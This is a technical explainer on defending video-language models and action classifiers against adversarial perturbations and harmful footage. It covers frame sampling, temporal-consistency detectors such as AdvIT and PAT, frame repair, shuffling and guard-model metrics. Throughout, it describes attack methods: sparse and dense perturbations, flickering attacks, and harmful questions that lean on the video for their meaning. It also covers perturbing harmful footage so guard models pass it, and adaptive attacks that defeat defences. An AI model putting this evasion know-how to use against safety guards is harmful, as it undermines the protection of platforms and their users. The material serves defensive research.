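# Defending video models with temporal consistency checks, frame-level guards and safety training

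## How video reaches a model, and what can go wrong

A video-language model is a language model that takes video frames and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe footage, search archives, answer questions about a recording and monitor traffic or security cameras. Google's Gemini models are commercial examples, while Molmo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has public weights, code and training data. A model can fail because someone has altered the pixels of a clip, because the footage itself is harmful, or because the user is asking for something that becomes clear only when the question is combined with the footage. Defences include detectors that compare neighbouring frames, methods that clean a clip before the model receives it, guard models that check whether an input or output breaks a safety policy, and further training of the model itself. The point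 at which a defence acts, between the video file and the answer, largely determines what it can catch.

### From file to answer

Video compression bundles neighbouring frames into groups and stores most of them as changes relative to others in the group, rather than as separate pictures. A decoder therefore often has to decode part of a group to recover a single frame. According to *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026), this is why extracting a dense set of frames takes far more work than extracting a few evenly spaced ones.

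Most systems pass only a few of a video's frames to the model, a step called frame sampling. Gemini samples one frame per second by default, and Google warns in its documentation that this rate may miss details in rapid motion. The model in *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes two frames per second, up to 128 frames in most of its training and 384 in testing. When a video is too long for that rate, the model receives the maximum number of frames, spaced evenly across the video and always including the last one. In testing, it would receive 384 of the 18,000 frames in a ten-minute video at 30 frames per second, or about one every 1.6 seconds. The other 98% would never reach the encoder. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that no encoder can recover an event from a frame that sampling left out.

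A vision encoder then cuts each sampled frame into small square patches and computes a vector for every patch. A second component, the connector, converts these vectors into a form that the language model can read. In the notation of Wu and colleagues,

z = P(E(x)),

where x is the set of sampled frames, E the encoder, P the connector and z the resulting sequence of visual tokens. The connector usually compresses as well. Molmo2 pools each block of 3×3 patches in a video frame into one token, against 2×2 for a still image, and it does without the extra high-resolution crops that it uses for photographs. A frame of video therefore reaches the language model in coarser detail than the same picture would as a photograph.

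Some models also merge frames over time. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the first layer turns a fixed number of consecutive sampled frames into a single grid of tokens. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, merges two frames at a time (*TimeLens*, 2025). A change to one frame therefore affects tokens that also represent the frame it was merged with.

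Because the language model can process only a limited number of tokens, more frames mean less detail in each. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* compared three ways of using about 5,760 visual tokens: 16 frames at full resolution, 64 at half and 256 at a quarter. More frames at lower resolution consistently gave better results.

The language model finally receives one long sequence, which in Molmo2 contains the visual tokens, a written timestamp for each frame, any subtitles, and the user's text. The model generates its answer from this sequence one token at a time. It generates refusals the same way, and no separate component decides whether to reply unless the system's operator adds one.

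Newer systems follow these steps in a less fixed order. tbreak (2026) reported that Google launched an "agentic" mode for several Gemini models on 1 September 2026. In this mode, the model loads parts of the video as it works, and can change the frame rate and resolution or use the transcript, depending on the prompt. A defence that runs beforehand therefore cannot determine which frames the model will load.

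### The classifiers on which early defences were tested

The first defences for video protected action classifiers, simpler systems that take a short clip and pick one entry from a fixed list of actions. *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017) introduced a well-known example, I3D, and tested it on a dataset with 400 actions and clips of about ten seconds. At test time, the network processed up to 250 frames per clip, at 25 frames per second, and averaged its predictions over time. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (Jia, Wei and Cao, 2019), an early defence, used UCF-101, a smaller collection of 13,320 clips showing 101 actions. Its classifier combined an image network with a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next.

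Results on such classifiers do not transfer directly to video-language models. Jia and colleagues could run their classifier on each frame and check whether neighbouring frames received the same label. A video-language model produces free text about a whole clip, so there are no ready-made frame labels to compare.

At 25 frames per second, neighbouring frames are 0.04 seconds apart and nearly the same, a property known as temporal consistency. At one frame per second, the gap is 25 times as long, and even two clean frames may show quite different things. A detector that relies on neighbouring frames being nearly identical is therefore better applied to the decoded video, before sampling. The early experiments also provide no evidence about harmful answers, because an action classifier can name the wrong action but cannot explain how to build a weapon.

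### Three threats

A perturbation is a small change to pixel values, computed to make a model err, and a video that contains one is an adversarial video. In one example from *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018), a classifier labels a perturbed clip of a crawling baby as "PlayingBasketball", although a person notices no difference from the original. The footage and the viewer's purpose are both harmless, and the only failure is in the model's perception.

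These perturbations can be sparse, altering a few frames, or dense, altering every frame. Wei and colleagues used 40 frames per video and altered only the first few. Altering eight frames fooled the classifier on every test video, altering four fooled it on 91.8%, and altering one fooled it on 59.7%. The recurrent network carried the effect of the altered frames forward into the clean ones. Altering fewer frames required stronger changes, and the average perturbation score rose from 0.07 with all 40 frames altered to 1.93 with only one.

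A sparse attack is harder against a video-language model, because the model may not sample the altered frames. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *CAVALRY-V* that models choose their frames in different ways, so an attack on particular frames can work on one model and fail on another. They instead perturbed all frames, and lowered the quality of answers from commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, without access to the models' internals. An attacker who knows a specific model's sampling rule could still aim a sparse attack at the frames it uses. Molmo2, for instance, always includes the last frame, so an attacker could alter that frame knowing it will be sampled.

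Footage can also be openly harmful without any tampering. Suppose someone uploads a phone recording of a real beating and asks for a summary. The model may perceive the scene correctly, but the system still fails if its policy requires such footage to be flagged and nothing flags it. A news archive, though, may want to keep a recording that a children's service has to block. The test categories in *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) include violent crime, self-harm, sexual content and hate.

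In the third case, the video supplies a harmful meaning that the question leaves out. Liu and colleagues start from a request that mentions dropping a "high-yield explosive" and replace those words with "the device shown in the video". The new question looks innocent on its own, but a ten-second synthetic clip shows the explosive. On average, 24 models of that period gave harmful answers to questions rewritten this way 67.2% of the time.

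A defence against one of these threats may do nothing against another. A guard that correctly recognises the crawling baby lets the clip through, because no policy forbids crawling babies, and the classifier still mislabels it. A temporal consistency check would not flag the recording of the beating, because the motion is smooth from frame to frame. A method that removes perturbations would change the pixels slightly but leave the beating visible. In the device example, the question is worded neutrally and the object may look unremarkable in the video, so a filter has to check the two together to catch the threat.

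An attacker can also combine these threats by perturbing harmful footage so that a guard model classifies it as safe. This is possible because guard models are themselves neural networks that take pixels as input. Training a model to refuse does not solve this either, because refusal depends on the model detecting the harm, which the perturbation may also prevent.

### Where the defences sit

Input checks run first, on the decoded frames. They leave the model unchanged, which suits operators who rent a model and cannot retrain it. *AdvIT* (Xiao et al., 2019), an early detector, found more than 95% of adversarial frames by testing their temporal consistency. Such checks can be quick. *PAT* (2021), which detects sparse and dense attacks on action classifiers, took an average of 0.01 seconds per video on a graphics card of its day. Methods that try to remove a perturbation run at the same stage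 and pass the repaired clip to the model.

A guard model runs alongside the main model and may screen single frames, a whole clip, the clip together with the question, or the finished answer. Screening the answer doesn't depend on how the harm got in, but it happens only after the main model has generated it. A guard that screens video must also sample frames, so it can miss a short harmful segment that falls between them.

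Adversarial training and safety training have similar names and both change the model itself, but they address different problems. Adversarial training shows a model perturbed videos with the correct labels, so that it learns to perceive them correctly despite the perturbations. Safety training teaches a model to refuse or answer safely when a request or footage is harmful. There is no reason to expect training for one problem to fix the other.

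There has been little research on perturbations in video. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes research on video defences as notably lacking, and attributes the slow uptake of adversarial training to the computation it needs, since each training video requires a many-step attack. It also criticises Jia and colleagues for testing their repair methods only in a black-box setting, where the attacker cannot inspect the network. This left it unclear how well the methods work against a white-box attacker, who can inspect it. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence as well, is even harder to withstand.

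### How researchers measure success

The table defines the measures for a detector of attacked videos. For a guard model, "harmful" replaces "attacked" and "safe" replaces "clean".

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate, also called recall | Share of attacked items that the detector flags |
| False-positive rate | Share of clean items that the detector flags |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that really are attacked |
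| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| AUC | Chance that the detector ranks a random attacked item above a random clean one |
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that obtain the wrong or harmful output |
| False refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that a model refuses |

A detector's precision depends on how common attacks are, as well as on its detection rate and false-positive rate. If 1,000 of a platform's million videos carry an attack, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 950 attacked videos and 9,990 clean ones, so its precision is under 9%. Experiments often use equal numbers of attacked and clean videos, which would raise the same detector's precision to about 99%.

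The meaning of a figure also depends on whether it counts frames or videos. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean frames, and the system rejects any video with at least one flagged frame, a clean video with 100 checked frames has a 63% chance of rejection, assuming errors on different frames are independent. Errors on neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the true figure is probably lower, though still far above 1%.

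Most detectors produce a score, and the operator flags inputs that score above a chosen threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as that threshold moves, and AUC is the area under the curve. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Because AUC covers all thresholds, including many that no operator would use, it can hide weak performance at the low false-positive rates that large platforms need.

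A low attack success rate means little without the false refusal rate, because a model that refuses every request blocks all attacks but also rejects every harmless request. Counting successes is simple for a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong. Free text needs a judge, usually another language model, and judges make mistakes. Liu and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human verdicts on 1,132 answers. A judge that only searched for keywords counted 46.4% of the harmless answers as harmful and missed 0.7% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, counted 12.2% of the harmless answers as harmful and missed 28.6% of the harmful ones. Liu and colleagues' own method prompts a large language model for a harm score from 1 to 5, averages the possible scores weighted by the probability the model gives each, and applies a threshold fitted to human verdicts.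 It agreed with people on 91% of answers.

These error rates are large enough to change a study's main result. If half of a model's answers were truly harmful, the keyword judge would give an attack success rate of about 73%, and Llama Guard 3 would give about 42%. Attack success rates from papers that used different judges are therefore not directly comparable.

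## Detecting altered video by disagreement between neighbouring frames

Very little changes between neighbouring frames in ordinary footage, so a model that processes them separately should give nearly the same output for each. An attacker fits a perturbation to the exact pixel values of particular frames, and its effect tends to fade when those values change even slightly. An altered frame should therefore produce a different output from its neighbours. A detector can check for this disagreement without information about how the attacker computed the perturbation.

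This method assumes that neighbouring frames agree in clean video and that altered frames disagree with their neighbours. The detector raises a false alarm when clean neighbours disagree and misses the attack when altered frames agree with theirs. Three detectors published between 2019 and 2022 relied on these assumptions. Their tests used action classifiers and other vision systems of that time, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show where the assumptions hold and where they fail.

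### Footage that breaks the premises

Even in unaltered video, a classifier's predictions for neighbouring frames disagree more often than the argument assumes. For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2021), Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues collected 3,139 groups of near-identical video frames. Each group had a central frame and about 20 neighbours, taken from the ten frames (roughly 0.3 seconds) on either side. Human reviewers discarded neighbours that looked noticeably different. Shankar and colleagues then compared each of 47 image classifiers' accuracy on the central frames with its accuracy on the worst frame in each group. The median drop was 16 percentage points on one dataset and 10 on the other. A 16-point drop means that, in at least 16% of groups, the classifier was right about the central frame and wrong about a near-copy of it.

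This measure takes the worst of about 20 neighbours, so any given pair of frames disagrees less often than it suggests. But a detector that checks every frame of a clip has many chances to find a disagreement. Better models' predictions change less between neighbouring frames. CLIP, for example, which learned from 400 million captioned images, lost only 6.1 and 6.7 points.

Neighbouring frames are no longer similar when there is fast motion. The reviewers rejected about 19% of the candidate pairs, some for wrong labels and others for significant motion, blur or a changed background. A detector for ordinary uploads has to handle pairs with these changes too.

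At a scene cut, the last frame of one shot and the first frame of the next may have nothing in common. A detector can reduce the resulting false alarms by comparing each frame with both neighbours, since a frame beside an ordinary cut still matches its neighbour in the same shot. This doesn't help with a single inserted frame, such as a white flash between two shots, which differs from both neighbours just as a single altered frame would.

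Flashing lights repeat that pattern. Footage of a concert or a police car can alternate between bright and dark frames for seconds at a time, and a model's output may alternate with it. Attackers can exploit this resemblance, for example with the flickering attack, which changes the colours of the frames over time and can look like a change in lighting. A detector tuned to accept footage with flashing lights may therefore miss some of these attacks.

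A static shot causes few false alarms, because clean frames of an empty room are almost identical and so are the model's outputs. But attacks are also easiest to miss in a static shot. If an attacker adds the same perturbation to every frame, the altered frames are almost identical too, and the model gives the same wrong output for all of them. The only disagreement is between the altered video and the original, which the detector does not have. Attacks on video-language models already include perturbations that stay fixed across frames and, in the work of Zhang and colleagues, perturbations that follow the motion.

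### AdvIT: comparing a frame with a prediction of it

Xiao et al. tried to remove the effect of motion before making the comparison. Their detector, AdvIT, checks the current frame against k earlier ones. For each earlier frame, a neural network called FlowNet estimates the optical flow, which is how far each pixel moves between that frame and the current one. AdvIT adds a little random noise to the flow and moves the earlier frame's pixels along it. The result is a pseudo frame, a prediction of the current frame made from older pixels:

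pseudo frame = warp(R(Xₜ₋ᵢ, Xₜ) + noise, Xₜ₋ᵢ),

where Xₜ is the current frame, Xₜ₋ᵢ the frame i steps earlier, and R the flow estimator. The protected model then processes both the current frame and the pseudo frames. AdvIT flags the current frame if the outputs differ too much.

If the earlier frames are clean, the pseudo frames built from them carry no perturbation, so the model should give its normal output. If the earlier frames are also attacked, moving and blending their pixels to build the pseudo frames should still disturb the perturbations.

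The comparison depends on the task. An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds, and AdvIT measures how well two boxes coincide by their intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = A / (wh + w′h′ − A),

where A is the area the boxes share and wh and w′h′ are their own areas. Two 10×10 boxes, one shifted sideways by two pixels, share an area of 80 and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. For every box in the pseudo frame, AdvIT finds the highest IoU with any box in the current frame, and then averages these values. If one object keeps its box exactly and the box around another disappears, the average is 0.5, provided that the remaining box does not overlap the missing one.

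This definition misses two kinds of change. The average does not use the labels on the boxes, so an attack that turns "person" into "dog" without moving the box does not lower it. It also starts from the boxes in the pseudo frame, so a phantom object that appears only in the current frame does not affect the score.

For action recognition, AdvIT judges the whole clip. The classifier gives every frame a score for every action. AdvIT strings these scores into one long list, with 4,040 entries for 40 frames and 101 actions, and converts the list into probabilities P that add up to 1. It does the same for the pseudo frames to obtain Q. It then compares the two using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart:

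KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The result depends on which set comes first, so AdvIT averages the results from both orders. In a simplified case with two classes, a change from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.85, 0.15) gives about 0.01, while a reversal from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.10, 0.90) gives 1.76.

Xiao et al. first tested AdvIT on attacks that computed a perturbation for each frame independently. For segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, AdvIT's detection AUC was 100% in every setting. For human pose estimation and object detection, it ranged from 97% to 100%. The 97% result was for an attack on the "person" class in object detection, when AdvIT used one earlier frame for comparison and that frame was also under attack. Using five earlier frames raised the AUC to 100%.

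They then varied the maximum size of the perturbation, on the scale of 0 to 255 that pixel values use:

| Task | Earlier frames (k) | AUC, size 2 | AUC, size 16 | AUC, size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 1, 3 or 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Object detection | 1 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 83.5% |
| Object detection | 3 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| Object detection | 5 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.15% |
| Pose estimation | 1 | 98.4% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
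| Pose estimation | 3 | 98.6% | 98.4% | 96.6% |
| Pose estimation | 5 | 98.7% | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Larger perturbations were harder to detect, most clearly on object detection tasks, but using more earlier frames recovered much of the lost detection performance. A large perturbation may distort the estimated flow. It may also persist better through warping when the earlier frames are perturbed too.

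The pseudo frames did not need to be accurate. In segmentation, Xiao et al. added enough noise to the flow to raise the prediction error from about 0.045 to 0.16, and AdvIT still found every attack.

AdvIT did much worse in an independent test on newer action classifiers. In *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024) tried it on four classifiers and four attacks, with equal numbers of clean and attacked videos. The AUC averaged 0.552, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. AdvIT worked against projected gradient descent (PGD), which refines a perturbation on all frames over many steps, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.97. The AUC was only 0.38 to 0.51 against a one-step version of this kind of attack, 0.37 to 0.58 against an attack on a single frame, and 0.25 to 0.54 against the flickering attack. In eight of the 16 combinations it was below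 0.5, which means that attacked videos tended to look more consistent than clean ones.

The confidence of the wrong answers probably explains much of this. Under PGD, the classifiers gave the wrong action an average probability of 0.92 to 0.99, compared with 0.06 to 0.39 under the flickering attack. An unsure classifier spreads its probability over many actions, and switching to pseudo frames may hardly change that spread, while a confident answer on a clean video can change more.

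Mumcu and Yilmaz also found that AdvIT performed worse as PGD perturbations became weaker, the opposite of the trend in object detection. They were proposing a competing detector, and their classifiers process a clip as a whole, whereas the original experiment used a frame-by-frame network. A version of AdvIT adapted to whole-clip classifiers might do better. But the original evidence on action recognition came from one classifier and one attack, so the later test is the better guide to how AdvIT performs across attacks.

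The flow estimator is another weak point, because it is also a neural network. *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) showed that attackers can mislead such networks, even by placing a printed pattern in a real scene. Classical flow methods resisted these attacks. An attacker could cause false alarms by misleading the flow network, since a bad flow estimate spoils the pseudo frame. Evading detection is harder, because the pseudo frame has to produce the same wrong output as the altered frame. Xiao et al. reported that an adaptive attack with this aim left the detection rate almost unchanged.

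AdvIT's developers reported a running time of about 0.03 to 0.4 seconds and described it as real-time. If the figure applies to each frame, only the fast end of the range keeps up with playback at 25 frames per second. Comparing against each additional earlier frame requires another flow estimate and another run of the protected model. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) points out that AdvIT only reports an attack, so the operator still has to decide what to do with the video.

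### Jia and colleagues: counting the odd frames out

The detector from Jia and colleagues is simpler, because it compares labels and needs no optical flow. They cut the links between frames in their classifier's recurrent network, so that each frame received a label of its own. A frame counts as an exception if its label differs from the labels of both neighbours. The index α is the share of exception frames in the video:

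α = (1/T) Σ [f(n−1) ≠ f(n) and f(n+1) ≠ f(n)], for n = 2 to T − 1,

where T is the number of frames and f(n) is the label of frame n. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. (The paper prints the upper limit as T, but the last frame has no later neighbour.) Jia and colleagues treated a video as clean if α was below 0.175, as a sparse attack from 0.175 up to 0.3, and as a dense attack from 0.3 upwards.

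The rule is easy to apply by hand. Suppose a ten-frame clip shows archery (A), and the classifier sometimes answers bowling (B) or cycling (C):

| Labels of the ten frames | Exception frames | α | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B A A C A A A A | 3 and 6 | 0.2 | Sparse attack |
| A A A A A B B B B B | None | 0 | Clean |
| A A B B A A A A A A | None | 0 | Clean |
| A B A B A B A A A A | 2 to 6 | 0.5 | Dense attack |

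A cut from archery to bowling would produce the second row, and the index handles it correctly. In the third row, an attacker has altered two consecutive frames and given both the same wrong label, so neither counts as an exception. The labels in the last row could come from an attack or from a clean clip with a flashing light.

Short attacks can also stay below the threshold. If all the clean frames in a 40-frame clip agree, four altered frames in a row can produce at most four exceptions, so α cannot exceed 0.1. Four altered frames were enough for Wei and colleagues to fool their classifier on most test videos.

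Jia and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.175 because it gave the best F1 score, 77%, with a precision of 68% and a recall of 88%. With 100 attacked and 100 clean videos in the test, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 41%. The detector flags 88 of the attacked videos, and since these make up 68% of everything it flags, it flags about 129 videos in total, including about 41 clean ones.

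The paper instead describes a set of 500 clean videos and 1,000 attacked ones, with a sparse and a dense attack on each clean video. With that mix, the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of 83%. But the stated set cannot have produced the published table. At the table's lowest threshold, 0.075, recall is 95% and precision is 58%. A recall of 95% means the detector flagged 950 attacked videos, so even if it had also flagged all 500 clean ones, its precision would have been about 66%. The figures for the next three thresholds are also impossible, because each would require more than 500 flagged clean videos. Equal numbers of clean and attacked videos would make the figures possible at every threshold, so 41% is the more plausible false-positive rate.

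A stricter threshold helps only a little, because at 0.25 the false-positive rate is still about 27% under the same assumption, and recall drops to 62%. If 1,000 in a million videos were attacked, the chosen threshold would catch 880 of them and also flag about 414,000 clean ones. The flicker that Shankar and colleagues measured on clean frames is a likely cause of these false positives.

The index is not much better at telling the two kinds of attack apart. At the threshold of 0.3, precision for dense attacks was 58% and recall 75%, on a set with 500 attacks of each kind. These figures imply that the index misclassified about 54% of the sparse attacks as dense. This matters because Jia and colleagues use the classification to choose how to repair the frames.

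### PAT: looking for the perturbation in the pixels

*PAT* describes a detector that leaves the protected model out of the comparison and works on the pixels alone. It averages the frames before and after the current one, and subtracts the current frame:

transition frame = (Xₜ₋₁ + Xₜ₊₁) / 2 − Xₜ.

Where nothing moves, the three frames are equal and cancel out. This removes most of the background and leaves the moving object, the area around it, and any perturbation that differs between the frames. A perturbation that a person cannot see in the original frame can then become clearly visible.

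If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to only one frame, that frame's transition frame changes by −δ and each neighbour's changes by δ/2, leaving traces in three places. If the attacker adds the same δ to all three frames in the formula, it cancels out and the transition frame is the same as for the clean video, apart from rounding, so the detector cannot reveal the change. At a scene cut, half the difference between the two shots remains in the transition frames on either side.

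A small neural network then classifies each transition frame as clean or altered. To avoid tying it to particular attacks, the developers trained it on pseudo perturbations, made by adding random Gaussian noise to clean transition frames. For each training frame, they drew a new standard deviation for the noise, between 0.0001 and 0.05.

Using transition frames and varying the noise strength both improved accuracy. On UCF-101, the detector classified 83.6% of frames correctly for a sparse attack and 83.5% for a dense one. Training the network on ordinary frames instead of transition frames lowered these figures to 52.3% and 51.1%, close to guessing. With transition frames but a fixed noise strength of 0.01, the network reached 80.1% on the sparse attack but only 64.7% on the dense one.

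The detector flags a video if at least three of its frames look altered. With this rule, it found 92.9% of sparse attacks and 88.3% of dense attacks on UCF-101, and 80.7% of sparse attacks on Jester, a dataset of hand gestures.

The three-frame rule suits the short clips tested, which had 40 frames on UCF-101 and 16 on Jester. If the network wrongly flagged 1% of clean frames, and its errors were independent, fewer than 1% of clean 40-frame clips would reach three flags. At a 5% error rate, about 32% would. A ten-minute video at 25 frames per second has 15,000 frames, so even a 1% error rate would produce about 150 false flags, and the detector would reject almost every clean video that long. For long videos, an operator would need a rule based on the share of flagged frames, or on flags within a short window.

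On UCF-101, *PAT* lists an AUC of 97.6% for its own detector on the sparse attack and 97% for AdvIT. It also lists 77% for Jia and colleagues' detector, compared with 94.2% for its own on sparse and dense attacks together. The 77% may be an F1 score rather than an AUC, because Jia and colleagues reported an F1 score of 77% at their chosen threshold.

The detector needs only simple arithmetic and a small network, so it takes an average of 0.01 seconds to check a 40-frame clip at 112×112 pixels. At that rate, a ten-minute video of 15,000 frames would take just under four seconds, not counting decoding time. Larger frames would take longer.

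### What has followed for video-language models

No published work appears to test AdvIT, the index α or PAT on a video-language model. The closest evidence is in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven defences on five such models. One of the eleven, VideoPure, was built for video. It tries to remove perturbations, and uses the optical flow between neighbouring frames to keep the cleaned clip coherent. However, it received only the 32 frames that each model had sampled. In a ten-minute video, these would be about 19 seconds apart if evenly spaced, and the flow between them would not correspond to any real motion.

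All the test videos contained harmful footage that the models had missed. With VideoPure, the models recognised it in 3.4% of cases, compared with an average of 4.2% for the ten defences designed for images. These figures are weak evidence of how the defences handle perturbations, because the attackers had hidden harmful scenes instead of computing small pixel changes. But Zhu and colleagues point out that the sampling problem affects every method that depends on continuous motion. On sampled frames, AdvIT would build its pseudo frames from the wrong scene, and PAT's transition frames would contain the difference between unrelated pictures. Running the detector before sampling avoids this, but the operator must then process every frame, including many that the model never receives.

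Some detectors do not rely on comparing neighbouring frames. Mumcu and Yilmaz's detector uses CLIP to rate how well 32 frames of the video match the name of each possible action, then measures the KL divergence between these ratings and the action classifier's probabilities. When it treated the classifier's chosen action as certain, the detector averaged 0.911 and never fell below 0.837 on the 16 combinations where AdvIT averaged 0.552. With the classifier's actual probabilities, it averaged 0.736, which supports the idea that wrong answers are hard to detect when the classifier is unsure.

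The method does not depend on smooth motion, so using the same perturbation on every frame does not help an attack evade it. However, the method needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a video-language model that writes free text does not have. Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge that an attack that also fools CLIP could evade detection.

*USAD* (2026) compares a suspect clip with clean footage of the same action. It uses a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the frames of the two clips to find how large a difference would arise by chance. Against a sparse attack on UCF-101, it detected 81.5% of attacked videos without a false alarm. The experiment covered only two of the 101 actions, and an operator who accepts arbitrary uploads would rarely have suitable clean footage.

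The best recent figures come from work on robots. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) protects models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Its detector checks whether the robot's appearance in the image matches its body sensor readings. The developers set the threshold without using any attacks, by adding random noise patches to clean images and keeping false alarms on them below 5%. On two robot models, OpenVLA and π₀, the detector found 97.8% and 93.8% of attacked observations on average, with false-positive rates of 1.7% and 0.9% on clean ones. The detector can check images against the robot's joint readings because changing the pixels does not alter those readings, but an uploaded video file usually comes with no comparable data.

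## Removing a perturbation instead of only detecting it

Blocking every flagged video also blocks clean ones that the detector flagged by mistake, and human review is slow. An operator can instead repair flagged videos and let the model process them. If the repair barely affects clean footage, false alarms do little harm, and the operator could even repair every upload without running a detector.

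### Rebuilding or compressing the frames

Jia and colleagues designed two repairs and used the index α to choose between them. For a suspected sparse attack, temporal repair rebuilds each altered frame from an earlier one, much as video compression does. It divides the frame into patches and searches the earlier frame for the closest match to each, using the mean absolute difference (MAD) between pixels:

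MAD(i, j) = (1/MN) Σ |fₖ(p + m, q + n) − fₖ₋₁(p + m + i, q + n + j)|,

where fₖ is the current frame, fₖ₋₁ the earlier one, M×N the patch size, (p, q) the patch's corner and (i, j) the shift between the two patches. The sum covers every pixel (m, n) in the patch. The repair keeps the best match and adds back the residual, which is whatever difference remains, after rounding it coarsely.

If the earlier frame is clean, the perturbation ends up in the residual, where rounding can remove it. For example, rounding to the nearest 10 turns a perturbation of 3 brightness levels into 0 and a real change of 42 into 40. The actual method rounds frequency components instead of single pixels. If the earlier frame is also under attack, the matching patch contains its own perturbation, which rounding the residual does not remove. Temporal repair therefore needs clean neighbouring frames, so it does not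 work against a dense attack, which perturbs them all.

For a suspected dense attack, spatial repair processes each frame separately. One network compresses the frame to its main structure and another reconstructs the full frame from that, which removes much of the perturbation. Jia and colleagues used networks trained on small photographs and did not retrain them on video.

They tested the sparse attack on their recurrent classifier and the dense attack on C3D, a network that processes several frames together:

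| Classifier and videos | No repair | Temporal repair | Spatial repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, clean | 78% | 76% | 66% |
| Recurrent, sparse attack | 31% | 64% | 55% |
| C3D, clean | 89% | 88% | 81% |
| C3D, dense attack | 59% | 59% | 73% |

Temporal repair did nothing against the dense attack, but it lowered accuracy on clean videos by only one or two percentage points. This small drop partly makes up for the detector's many false alarms, since a clean video mistaken for a sparse attack usually keeps its correct label. Spatial repair worked on both attacks but lowered accuracy on clean videos by 8 to 12 points.

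Combining the detector with both repairs helped less than these figures suggest. On a set of 500 clean videos and 1,000 attacked videos that had fooled the classifier, half with sparse attacks and half with dense ones, the full system raised accuracy from 26% to 48%. Spatial repair alone reached 44% and temporal repair alone 41%. Much of each total comes from the clean videos, because a classifier that got 78% of them right and every attacked video wrong would score 26%. If clean accuracy under each repair matched the table, spatial repair alone recovered about 33% of the attacked videos and the full system recovered between 33% and 39%, so choosing the repair with α added at most six points.

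### Shuffling the frames

Action classifiers often need little information about the order of events, because a horse and a rider are enough to recognise riding. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took 1,900 videos that four classifiers all labelled correctly and replaced each with a single frame repeated throughout. The classifiers still got 62% to 69% of them right.

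Perturbations depend much more on frame order. A dense attack computes the changes to all frames together, so each frame's perturbation suits its position in the clip. Even when every frame of a video was the same, the attack produced a different pattern for each position. Hwang and colleagues then repeated single frames from attacked videos. Accuracy rose from 0.3–8.3% to 46–61%, although every frame still carried a perturbation.

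The repair replaces each short run of frames with a run of equal length from a random position nearby. For example, frames 14 to 16 might replace frames 10 to 12. The classifier processes ten versions of the video, each with a different random order, and combines the results.

| Network | Clean, shuffled | Dense attack, no repair | Dense attack, shuffled | Single-frame attack, shuffled | Flickering attack, shuffled |
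|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 97.7% | 82.8% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 2.3% | 89.1% | 95.4% | 80.4% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 8.3% | 70.3% | 86.5% | 71.2% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 1.8% | 37.6% | 48.3% | 73.3% |

X3D is the exception because a perturbation computed for one frame also works on nearby frames, so moving it a few positions does not disable it. An existing method that removes noise from each frame did better on X3D, scoring 74.4% under the dense attack and 90.1% on clean videos.

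Hwang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that averages over many random orders. Accuracy on SlowFast remained at 94.8%, and they suggested that there were too many possible orders for the attack to cover. Later tests in *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contradict this. An attack that averaged over 20 random runs reduced accuracy on SlowFast to 5.9% on one dataset and 3% on another. Shuffling left accuracy between 2% and 13% across all the paper's adaptive attacks and both classifiers.

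Shuffling also failed against an attacker who did not know about it. An attack called TT computes its perturbation over several reorderings of the video, so the perturbation does not depend on any one order. TT reduced accuracy to between 4% and 13%. A perturbation that is the same on every frame would also survive shuffling. Unlike an action classifier, a video-language model may have to answer questions about which event came first, and shuffling could make that impossible.

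### Covering a printed patch

An attacker can also print an adversarial patch on a T-shirt and walk past a camera. The patch is visible and strong but confined to a small area, so a defence can cover it and keep the rest of the frame. *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes Themis, a system that does this for object detectors.

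A patch has to control the output from a small area, so it produces strong responses close together in the network's first layer. In a test on about 12,000 images, the 200 strongest responses formed a single cluster in about 86% of patched images, while about 80% of clean images had more than three clusters. Themis treats dense groups of strong responses as candidate patches, then covers each one in turn and reruns the detector. If covering only one of the candidates changes the result, Themis treats that candidate as the patch and uses the result with it covered. If there is only one candidate, Themis compares the results with and without it covered.

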